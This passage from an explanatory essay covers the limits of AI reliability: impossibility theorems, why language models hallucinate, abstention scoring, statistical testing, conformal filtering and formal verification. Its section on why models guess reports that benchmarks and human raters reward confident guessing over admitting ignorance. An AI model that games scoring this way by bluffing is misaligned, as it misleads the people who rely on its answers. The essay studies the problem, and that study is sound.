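    if A's verdict on G is "always stops":
        run forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

1. If A answers "always stops", G runs forever, so A has made a false claim.
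2. If A answers "does not always stop", G stops, so A has made a false claim again.
3. An accurate A must therefore answer "don't know", and G then stops.

Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps and conclude that G always stops, but A can't give that answer without making it false. This simple version assumes that A always finishes and makes no random choices. The full proof covers other systems by using a program that inspects a written record of A's run instead of running A.

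The person has an advantage because G consults A, not the person. A program that consulted the person and did the opposite of what they said would defeat them too, and a second AI system that assumed A's accuracy could certify G. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general, unlike J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argued for this from Gödel's theorem.

The theorem is little help in estimating how much a useful system must leave unanswered. Under the paper's definition, a system is less than human-level if it fails on a single problem that a person can solve, so the theorem establishes only that at least one such problem exists. G is also contrived, because it does the opposite of what A predicts. A patient's disease doesn't depend on a model's diagnosis in this way.

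Developers could train a new system to recognise G, but the same construction would produce another program that the new system can't judge. The problem also arises when the question is only whether a program stops within a fixed number of steps. For any number of steps T, Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program that stops if A predicts that it won't stop within T steps, and otherwise keeps running. If A is accurate, a short proof shows that the program won't stop within T steps. But A has to abstain unless it runs for almost T steps, which is impractical if T is large enough.

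Allowing some inaccuracy doesn't remove the limit either. If A's probabilities only have to be within 25 percentage points of the truth, A still always abstains on some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%. Similar results hold for other properties of programs, including whether they ever do something harmful.

Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that programs that call the system judging them may become more plausible as AI becomes more general. An AI code reviewer might well have to assess software that uses the same AI. This causes difficulty only if the software also contradicts the reviewer's verdict. An attacker could write such software, but a reviewer that abstained on it would lose little.

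### Different wordings of the same question

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar limit for systems that must handle every wording of a question. In its main example, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second. To minimise the total time, the patient should receive only the second treatment, for 2 seconds. If the rates were equal, any split between the treatments would take the same time.

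The wordings can differ in how they describe the numbers. A question can specify a rate with a program that computes it ever more precisely, for example by printing 0.5, 0.50, 0.500 and so on. Even after the programs for both rates have printed a million zeros after the 5, the rates may be equal, or the next digit may differ. An AI that always answers has to stop reading at some point. Someone who has its code can write a program that prints zeros until the AI recommends a treatment, then prints a digit that makes the other treatment faster.

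The result is a paradox because a specialised AI can solve all the same problems if each has one fixed wording. Only one problem in the paper's collection is a tie, with more than one correct answer. A programmer could store an answer to its single wording and have the AI compare digits in all the other problems, where a difference must eventually appear. If the wording is unrestricted, no program can recognise every description of the tie.

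The theorem applies to an AI that must always answer and must accept every equivalent wording and questions of any length. Such an AI gives infinitely many wrong answers, however fast its computer. If it may abstain, it can be completely reliable. Bastounis and colleagues describe an AI that works for a set number of minutes, then outputs either a correct answer with an explanation or "I don't know". With enough time, it answers every question in the collection except the tie. But no program can work out in advance which questions it will eventually answer, so the AI has to attempt each one and abstain if time runs out.

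Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no randomised checker can detect these errors with probability above 50% on every input. They conclude that a general AI can't be "almost sure". This conclusion applies to guarantees that cover every input, so a checker could still be right on 95% of the questions people actually ask.

The paradox has limited practical force. The paper's recipe produces a question slightly longer than the AI's own code, or about 20 billion characters for a network with 10 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, although shorter failures also exist, according to the paper. In the treatment example, a wrong choice between nearly equal rates also wastes almost no time. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues for more abstention but doesn't apply the theorem directly to current language models, because they lack the consistency it assumes.

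### Why language models guess

These theorems don't explain why language models invent birthdays and book titles, plausible falsehoods that researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

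Their explanation begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to produce text like its training data. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once. A statistical method due to Turing then implies that about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people not in the data. A model that imitates the source will state birthdays for such people too, and nearly all of those birthdays will be wrong because there is no pattern to learn.

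The paper proves a lower bound on the model's error rate:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *d*

Here *s* is the share of facts that appear once, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, *d*, measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model's outputs exceed a certain probability threshold and how often real text does. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. With *s* = 0.20, 364 wrong dates for each person, and a billion examples, the bound gives an error rate of at least 0.19 − *d*.

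Training usually makes *d* small, but a model can avoid these errors by departing from the statistics of its training data. A database that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have gone through just this first stage of training.

Later training could teach models to abstain, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. If one abstains on the remaining 40 and the other guesses with 10% success, the one that guesses scores 64 and the one that abstains scores 60. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial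 credit.

Training rewards can have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that models trained on their preferences learn to sound confident. Ravikumar cites a study of 20 datasets in which training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, though that average covers only two pairs of models.

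### Putting a price on wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

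*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

points from answering. That is 0.2 at 80% confidence, 0 at 75% and −0.6 at 60%, so answering pays only above 75%.

The rule also shows what reliability costs. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 80% on another 40, and 40% on the last 20. If it knows these probabilities and follows the rule, it can expect these results:

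| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 78 | 22 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 90% | 9 | 38 | 2 | 60 |

The 75% threshold avoids 12 wrong answers and gives up 8 right ones. Raising it to 90% avoids only 8 more wrong answers and gives up 32 right ones. A better-informed model would have to give up fewer right answers to be as reliable, so the number given up depends on what a system knows as well as on how cautious it is.

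Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question because the best policy depends on it. If it isn't stated, a cautious model may be better for some uses and a bold one for others. They also want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, since a few specialised tests of hallucination can't outweigh many tests that reward guessing.

A penalty for wrong answers works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. If a model is 95% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, it will keep answering and losing points. Training with the penalty might correct this overconfidence, but stating the penalty in a prompt may not.

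### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures guessing on difficult factual questions. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. This estimates how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted ignorance.

In autumn 2026, the rates for leading models differed widely. Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort both had a rate of 4%, while the scores Artificial Analysis published for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 imply a rate of about 57%.

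A model can have a high rate of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly and still be right most of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its responses were wrong. That is about 57% of the 21% that were not correct. The model often guessed on questions it couldn't answer, but there were few of them.

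Conversely, a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that always abstained would have a rate of 0%, just as a model that always reports the same modest confidence can pass a calibration test.

The net score avoids this problem because abstaining earns nothing. Deducting 1 point for a wrong answer also sets a modest standard of reliability, equivalent to a threshold of 50%. With the same answers, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 3 × 12 = 43 at a threshold of 75%, and 79 − 9 × 12 = −29 at 90%. The model might abstain more often if the questions stated those thresholds.

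Models have improved considerably on this test. When it appeared in late 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score, 13, but *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reported that its hallucination rate was 88%, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The questions have changed, but the fall from 88% to 4% among Google's models suggests that language models do not inevitably guess often.

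Rates from different tests may not be comparable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, about three hours later, 2%. A reader can't compare either figure with Artificial Analysis's rates without knowing which questions and responses it counts. The meaning of abstention also varies. Ravikumar distinguishes admitting ignorance from refusing on safety grounds, but the formula for Artificial Analysis's rate doesn't separate them.

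### Training models to recognise their limits

A common way to improve a model's reasoning is to have it attempt many problems and then train it on its correct solutions. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *EPICAR* that this makes models overconfident because they never learn to recognize their failures. Their method also shows the model each of its attempts, both correct and wrong, and trains it to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether the answer is correct. The probability it gives to "yes" serves as its confidence. A developer could have the model abstain when this confidence is below a threshold, but the experiments did not measure abstention.

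These are some of the results on mathematics problems:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | None added | 45.9% | 19.6 points | 0.73 |
| Qwen-3-8B | Correct solutions only | 49.5% | 17.9 points | 0.71 |
| Qwen-3-8B | EPICAR | 49.8% | 13.1 points | 0.80 |
| Llama-3-3B | None added | 7.6% | 37.6 points | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-3B | Correct solutions only | 7.4% | 38.2 points | 0.56 |
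| Llama-3-3B | EPICAR | 8.6% | 10.8 points | 0.57 |

Qwen-3-8B's accuracy rose, and so did its AUC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Llama-3-3B's calibration improved much more, but its AUC barely changed. It had mostly become less confident in all its answers, so a confidence threshold would discard right answers almost as readily as wrong ones.

Results for the smallest models were mixed. In Qwen-3-1.7B, the AUC rose from 0.41 to 0.64, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 10 to 30 points. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) pursues the same aim with reinforcement learning. It cites research in which even the best models misjudged their own competence in more than one case in five.

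## What samples of behaviour can establish

A model that has learned to abstain may still abstain on the wrong questions. A hospital that wants to use the model usually can't inspect its weights, but it can ask questions and check the answers. It can then use statistical methods to get a guarantee about the model's answers to new questions, as long as these resemble the ones it tested. A few thousand checked answers are enough to establish a modest failure rate, but showing that failures are very rare can require more tests than anyone can run.

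### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of cases, and a tester draws *n* cases independently at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* = ln 20, or about 3. A tester who sees no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/*n*, because any higher rate would have made that result less than 5% likely.

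If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* on its failure rate, at 95% confidence. The limit is 2.5% for a system that answered 120 questions about tables without an error, and 0.1% for one that completed 3,000 trials without a failure. A limit of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

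Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the more familiar formula for a confidence interval doesn't work when there are no failures, because it puts the upper limit at zero however few trials there were. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule of three to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because none of their patients has had a certain complication.

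"95% confident" describes how reliable the testing method is, not the probability that this particular model is good. If 20 developers each submit a model that fails on 0.1% of cases, on average one will get through 3,000 trials without a failure. A developer who keeps retraining and retesting a bad model will also eventually get a run with no failures. The trials must also be independent, because 3,000 rewordings of ten questions provide little more evidence than the ten questions.

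### What aviation engineers learned about testing

Engineers have already run into this problem with flight software. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA examined a requirement that software have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculates that software just meeting this requirement would average about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy would therefore take more than a million years to produce one expected failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

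One way to shorten the test is to extrapolate from the progress of debugging. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Separate teams can also write three versions of a program and have the versions vote on each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program is equally reliable.

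Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found that testing software brings diminishing returns. By the 40th failure of a military-style command system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures that testers could then claim. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70. Bugs that often cause failures appear early, and those that remain rarely cause them. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing software or retraining a network can also introduce new faults, so a clean record from before the change isn't enough to establish that the new version is reliable.

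Systems that rarely receive inputs are an exception. If software receives one input a day in use, but each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years shrink to 1.3 years. A diagnostic model is somewhat similar, because it can answer questions much faster than a hospital sees patients. But to support an upper limit of one error in a million cases, the hospital would also need to know the correct diagnosis in each of three million test cases. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns whether the test setup and the answer key are right. They also deny having set a universal numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

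### Removing claims until the rest are reliable

Many models fail far too often for any of this to matter. A developer can still get a guarantee by deleting the least certain parts of each answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that chooses a cut-off from labelled examples. The method works as follows:

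1. Collect a set of questions and the model's answers.
2. Split each answer into separate claims.
3. Score each claim. Mohri and Hashimoto's best method has the model answer the same question five more times and counts how many of the new answers contain the claim.
4. Have people label each claim true or false.
5. For each answer, note the highest score of any false claim. Keeping only claims that score above this number would make the answer entirely correct.
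6. Choose a cut-off from these numbers, and delete every claim in future answers that doesn't score above it.

Suppose a hospital has a model summarise ten patients' files, and each claim in the summaries is scored from 0 to 100. The highest-scoring false claims, one from each summary, have scores of 12, 18, 25, 31, 38, 44, 52, 61, 73 and 88. The hospital wants at least 80% of its filtered summaries to contain no false claims.

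The hospital uses the ninth number, 73, as the cut-off. The eighth, 61, would make eight of the ten summaries correct, but the guarantee has to cover an eleventh summary. If that one comes from the same source as the others, its number is equally likely to fall in any of 11 positions among theirs: below 12, between 12 and 18, and so on up to above 88. The chance that it is no higher than the eighth number is only 8/11, or 73%. For the ninth, the chance is 9/11, or 82%. In general, with *n* labelled answers and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the number in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

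A new summary contains four claims, with scores in parentheses: the patient takes warfarin (95), had a stroke in 2019 (81), is allergic to penicillin (70) and smokes (40). The filter keeps the warfarin and the stroke. If the allergy is real, the filter has removed an important fact, but the summary still counts as correct, as would an empty one. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 labelled summaries. With ten, even using the largest of their scores as the cutoff guarantees only 10/11, or 91%.

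The method works for any model and any way of scoring claims. Even random scores would give the promised rate, but the filter would have to delete many more true claims. Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 questions from each of three datasets. For short biographies, deleting about half the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%. On mathematics problems, deleting only about a tenth of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

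The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them was equally likely. A hospital that labels summaries of adults' files and then uses the filter on summaries of children's files has no guarantee. Even without such a change, the 80% is an average over questions and over possible sets of labelled answers. Summaries of routine cases might be correct 95% of the time and those of rare diseases 30%. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data at random, the share of correct answers typically varied by about 9 percentage points between splits.

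### Filtering a chain of reasoning

Deleting claims one at a time can break an argument by removing a step that later steps depend on. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of a proof that √2 is irrational, where "*p*² is even" makes sense only if the earlier step "*p*² = 2*q*²" is still there. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) therefore require each remaining step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it.

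GPT-4o draws a graph of which steps depend on which. For each possible cut-off, the filter removes the riskiest steps and every step that depends on them. The cut-off again comes from labelled examples, but people now judge whether the whole remaining chain is correct. On competition mathematics, about 90% of the filtered solutions met this standard, and the filter kept close to 80% of the steps.

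The filtered solutions also helped the model correct itself. GPT-4 initially got 28% of the problems wrong. Its error rate fell to 10% when the researchers gave it back its filtered solutions and asked it to fill in the gaps, but only to 26% when the solutions had been filtered one claim at a time. An error-free solution may still stop before reaching the answer. At a target of 90%, only 64% of the error-free solutions contained the correct final answer.

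The graphs rest on the assumption that adding correct information never invalidates a step that followed without it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), which extends the approach to scientific writing, makes the same assumption. The assumption holds for mathematical proofs but not for diagnoses, which a further scan can overturn.

### Why examples cannot certify every input

A guarantee about 80% or even 99.9% of cases allows some failures. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) ask how many examples it takes to rule out all failures. The tester knows the kind of system being tested, such as a circuit with at most a certain number of gates, but sees only its answers. A set of labelled examples certifies the system if every system of that kind that gets all the examples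 right also gets every other input right.

In a threshold circuit, each gate adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Certifying some functions takes a number of examples that grows only as a fixed power of the number of inputs. But if the circuit might have one more gate than the tester assumed, certifying any of these functions takes exponentially many examples.

Suppose a circuit decides from 40 yes-or-no findings whether a patient needs urgent care. A circuit with one extra gate could use that gate to reverse the verdict for a single combination of findings. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations, so there are as many faulty circuits, each wrong on a different one. Each example can expose only one of these circuits, so the tester has to try every combination to rule them all out. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove the same for a simplified transformer,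 where one extra attention head and six extra numbers at each position are enough to hide the fault.

Allowing a few mistakes doesn't help much. If the permitted number of mistakes grows only as a fixed power of the number of findings, the tester still needs exponentially many examples. If the tester instead permits a fixed share of mistakes, such as 0.1%, a manageable number of examples is enough. This agrees with the rule of three, under which 3,000 trials without a mistake support an upper limit of 0.1% on the error rate, whether there are a thousand possible inputs or a trillion. But with 1.1 trillion possible combinations, a 0.1% error rate means mistakes on about 1.1 billion of them.

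The theorem concerns faults that someone could build in, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked for faults that arise in ordinary training. They trained 150 small transformers to recognise whether a sum of two 10-digit binary numbers was correct. All passed checks based on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers in training and again in validation. On a much larger set of unseen sums, ten models made mistakes, typically about five each, and no two made a mistake on the same sum. Ten well-chosen examples would expose all ten models, but someone choosing at random would need 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of doing so. Of another 150 models trained on 12-digit numbers, 44 made mistakes.

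These models were wrong on only a few sums in three million, which hardly matters if the sums arrive at random. It matters a lot if an attacker can look for the failures, or if one of them would be catastrophic. The result also applies only to testers who see only the answers. Someone with the weights can look for an extra gate or prove bounds on the output. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether training makes some faults so unlikely that a tester can ignore them.

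### A statistical certificate for regulators

Laws such as the EU's AI Act require developers to show that high-risk systems are safe, but don't set an acceptable failure rate. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first set a maximum failure rate and define the range of conditions a certificate covers. They regard this as a value judgement, like setting a speed limit, that engineers shouldn't make on their own. The developer would then have to show that the system meets the limit, using two tools that don't require access to its weights.

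The tool RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many random variations of it, for example by adding glare. For each variation, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label. If these values follow a normal distribution, or do after a standard transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to estimate how often the network would output a wrong label. The other tool, gRoMA, averages the results for many inputs and adds a margin of error.

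The normal curve lets RoMA estimate the probability of failures that never appeared in the sample, which the rule of three doesn't do. This requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. On small aircraft-advisory networks, where an exact count is possible, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values. For language models reading text with random typing errors, the numbers often fail the test for normality, so the formal guarantee doesn't apply. RoMA was still accurate to within 0.17 percentage points in one such experiment. But Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic braking system, for which they adopt a failure rate of one in a billion from aviation, and an error of 0.17 percentage points is about two million times that rate.

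Hoeffding's inequality, the formula that gRoMA uses for its margin of error, gives the number of photographs needed in advance. At 99% confidence, a margin of one in a billion requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ photographs. If none of the photographs produces a failure, about 4.6 billion are enough to show, at the same confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a billion. The aviation limit, however, is one failure in a billion hours, while the tools measure failures per image. For a braking camera that processes ten images a second, that limit is about one failure in 36 trillion images.

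Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and leave certifying a real one to future work. They also acknowledge that random variations can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, which is the kind of fault the extra gate produces. Their proposal is more convincing for less extreme limits. An authority could require a failure rate below 0.1% on a defined population, and a few thousand independent trials would provide good evidence without assuming a normal distribution.

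### Using samples to refute

One counterexample refutes a claim about every input, so sampling is much better suited to showing that a system breaks a specification than to showing that it meets one. Potash, whose tests of seven frontier models were discussed earlier, used sampling to check coherence with the law of total probability, which requires a direct answer to equal the answer obtained by considering each possibility separately.

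In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. One of them, the Gazette, reports that it won't. From the records in the prompt, the probability that the Gazette is a careful source is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall chance must therefore be

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

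Other items concerned faults in machines, or claims with several linked parts. Some gave every number, while others used words such as "usually". Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts.

The gaps are in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On this scale, doubling a probability of 1% counts about as much as raising a probability of one-third to one-half. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points and a gap of 0.5 is about 12. Because a model's answers can vary with the wording, Potash also worded some questions three ways and estimated the part of the gap that remained across wordings.

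| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Gaps above 0.5, out of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 32 |

(The persistent gap can exceed the average because it gives more weight to large gaps and comes from a smaller set of questions.)

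The persistent gap was clearly above zero for Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and, by a small amount, GPT-6.1 Sol, which is good evidence that these four models are not fully coherent. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was zero, but the data are compatible with a gap of up to 0.14, so the test neither refuted nor established its coherence. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but much of GLM's came from unstable answers and would shrink if several attempts were averaged, whereas most of Gemini's would remain.

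Whether a model appears coherent also depends on which questions it is asked. When the machine and news-source items gave every number, no model's average gap was above 0.055, so all seven models would have appeared nearly coherent on a test made up only of such items. On claims with several linked parts described only in words, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was 0.80.

A failed test can show that a model falls short of LawZero's standard of closeness to the Bayesian posterior. The posterior is impractical to compute, but it always obeys the law of total probability. If a model's answers violate the law by a wide margin, at least one of them must be far from the posterior, though the test doesn't identify which. When the answers were badly inconsistent, the indirect answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

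Passing shows much less than failing. Even where GPT-6.1 Sol's direct and indirect answers agreed to within 0.1, the direct answer was wrong by 0.25 on average, or about 6 percentage points near 50%. Some of that error comes from turning words like "usually" into numbers. But a program could pass every test of this kind by calculating all its answers from a single table of probabilities filled in at random.

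## Whether a formal statement says what was meant

A proof checker, like a test of coherence, examines only how statements relate to each other, but a hospital wants to know about a patient. A formal statement may not mean the same as the sentence it translates. Even if it does, it may describe a model of the patient that differs from the actual patient.

### Proving the wrong sentence

Suppose a hospital asks an AI whether a drug has a safe dose that cures a certain infection. The AI answers yes and supplies this Lean proof:

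```
theorem safe_cure (Safe Cures : Nat → Prop) (h : ¬ Safe 1000) :
    ∃ d, Safe d → Cures d := ⟨1000, fun s => absurd s h⟩
```

Here `d` is a dose in milligrams, `∃` means "there is" and `¬` means "not". The only premise, `h`, is that 1,000 milligrams is not safe. The statement means "there is a dose that, if it is safe, cures the infection". In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the unsafe dose of 1,000 milligrams makes the statement true. The same proof works for any drug that is unsafe at that dose, even one that cures nobody. The correct translation replaces the last arrow with `∧` ("and").

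Ordinary wording can cause the same problem. "Patients with potassium below 3.5 and above 5.0 need a repeat test" is natural English for two groups of patients. If the translator keeps the "and", the formal premise describes patients whose potassium is both below 3.5 and above 5.0. No such patient exists, so a proof assistant will accept a proof that these patients need a repeat test and also a proof that they don't.

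A formal language's conventions can mislead too. Lean's main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as 0. If 5% of patients die on a new drug and none die on the old one, the ratio of the death rates is 0.05/0, which Lean evaluates as 0. One can then prove that the ratio is below 1, which looks like evidence for the new drug.

### How often translations go wrong

For questions about tables in ordinary language, Ren measured error rates of 3.3% for Claude Sonnet and 1.7% for Claude Opus. These rates come from only four and two mistranslations in 120 questions, so Sonnet's true rate could be as high as about 8%, and the difference between the models could easily be due to chance. Ren could count the errors because the benchmark has known answers, but a user with a new question has no known answer to check against.

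Even at the lower error rate, the chance of translating 50 sentences of a patient's file correctly would be a little over 40% if errors were independent.

In mathematics, roughly 13% of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main result. Some of that code may correctly state a lesser result, so this is not a rate of mistranslation. The risk of mistranslation also depends on the theorem. A reader can check the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute, but checking the statement of the classification of finite simple groups also requires checking the definitions of its 26 exceptions.

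### How to catch a mistranslation

One check is to have a model translate the formal statement back into English and compare the result with the original. This can reveal a missing condition, but a reader might accept "there is a dose that, if it is safe, cures the infection" because it sounds so much like the original.

A better check for the potassium example is to try to prove the opposite conclusion from the same premises. If that proof also succeeds, the premises contradict each other. For the drug example, one can test the statement on a case with a known answer, such as a drug whose safe doses all do nothing. The mistranslation is still provable for this drug, even though the intended statement is false.

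Having two models translate the sentence independently also helps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases where two candidate specifications differ, so that people can decide which one they meant. This can't reveal an error that both translations share, such as when both models misread "and" in the same way.

The same paper proposes training a translator and a prover together. A translation would count as correct if the prover could prove it and it helped to prove other statements, as the original statement did. The second condition is needed because rewarding provability alone would favour trivially true translations.

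A formal statement can faithfully translate a property that is the wrong one to check. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, tested networks that read brain signals to infer which movement a person is imagining. A certificate guaranteed that if the input changed by at most ε, the outputs would change by at most L × ε, where L is an upper bound on the network's sensitivity. At ε = 0.25 the certificate held for all nine people tested, yet deliberately chosen changes of that size cut one network's accuracy by 25.7%. If L were 100, the certificate would allow the outputs to change by 25, while a change of 1 might be enough to turn "left hand" into "right hand". Any network meets this bound if L is calculated correctly, so meeting it is not evidence of accuracy.

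### Guaranteed safe AI

Even the right formula doesn't contain the patient's body. Dalrymple and colleagues deal with this through what they call guaranteed safe AI, which has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which shows that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification relative to the world model.

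The AI can remain opaque because its outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them. The guarantee may be a proof that no violation can occur or an upper limit on the probability of one. A weaker guarantee is an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable as computation increases.

The paper's examples include a medical diagnosis agent with a model of the human body, but its specification is only a phrase about diagnosing diseases precisely. A dose is easier to formalise. Suppose an AI recommends a daily dose of a drug that is toxic above 20 milligrams per litre of blood:

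- The world model says that each day the kidneys remove at least 15% of the drug in the blood, and then the new dose adds to the rest.
- The specification says that the concentration never exceeds 20.
- The AI recommends a dose that adds 3.
- The verifier proves that if the concentration is at most 20 today, it will be at most 0.85 × 20 + 3 = 20 tomorrow. A patient who starts at or below 20 therefore never exceeds it.

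This proof is valid and covers every patient who fits the model, for any length of treatment. But the model does not fit a patient whose kidneys remove only 5% of the drug a day. That patient's concentration will pass 20 with the eighth dose and keep rising towards 60.

### The critics' case

Critics argue that this will happen whenever the system is complicated enough to matter. A drug's effect depends on the liver, other drugs, genes and much else. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, yet in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple bacterial cell.

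Even a perfect model would need the patient's present state as an input, and nobody can measure a body in enough detail to provide it. In 2024, Google researchers and their colleagues published a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and people had corrected only a small share of its cells by hand.

Existing guarantees are also much narrower than the proposal's examples. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers verified that its landing computer would work as designed, but they did not prove that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. The critics accept that AI will make proofs easier to produce, but they see little sign that it will supply the models and measurements. They also ask how anyone could tell whether a given machine is the one the proof describes.

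### Models that are accurate without being exact

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answers these objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Her main point is that a model can be accurate without being exact by allowing for every possibility consistent with what people know. This is called a sound overapproximation. The kidney model works this way. It doesn't predict a patient's concentration, and it needs only an assurance that the patient starts at or below 20, not an exact starting value. The model can leave out trillions of cells if someone can justify the figure of 15%.

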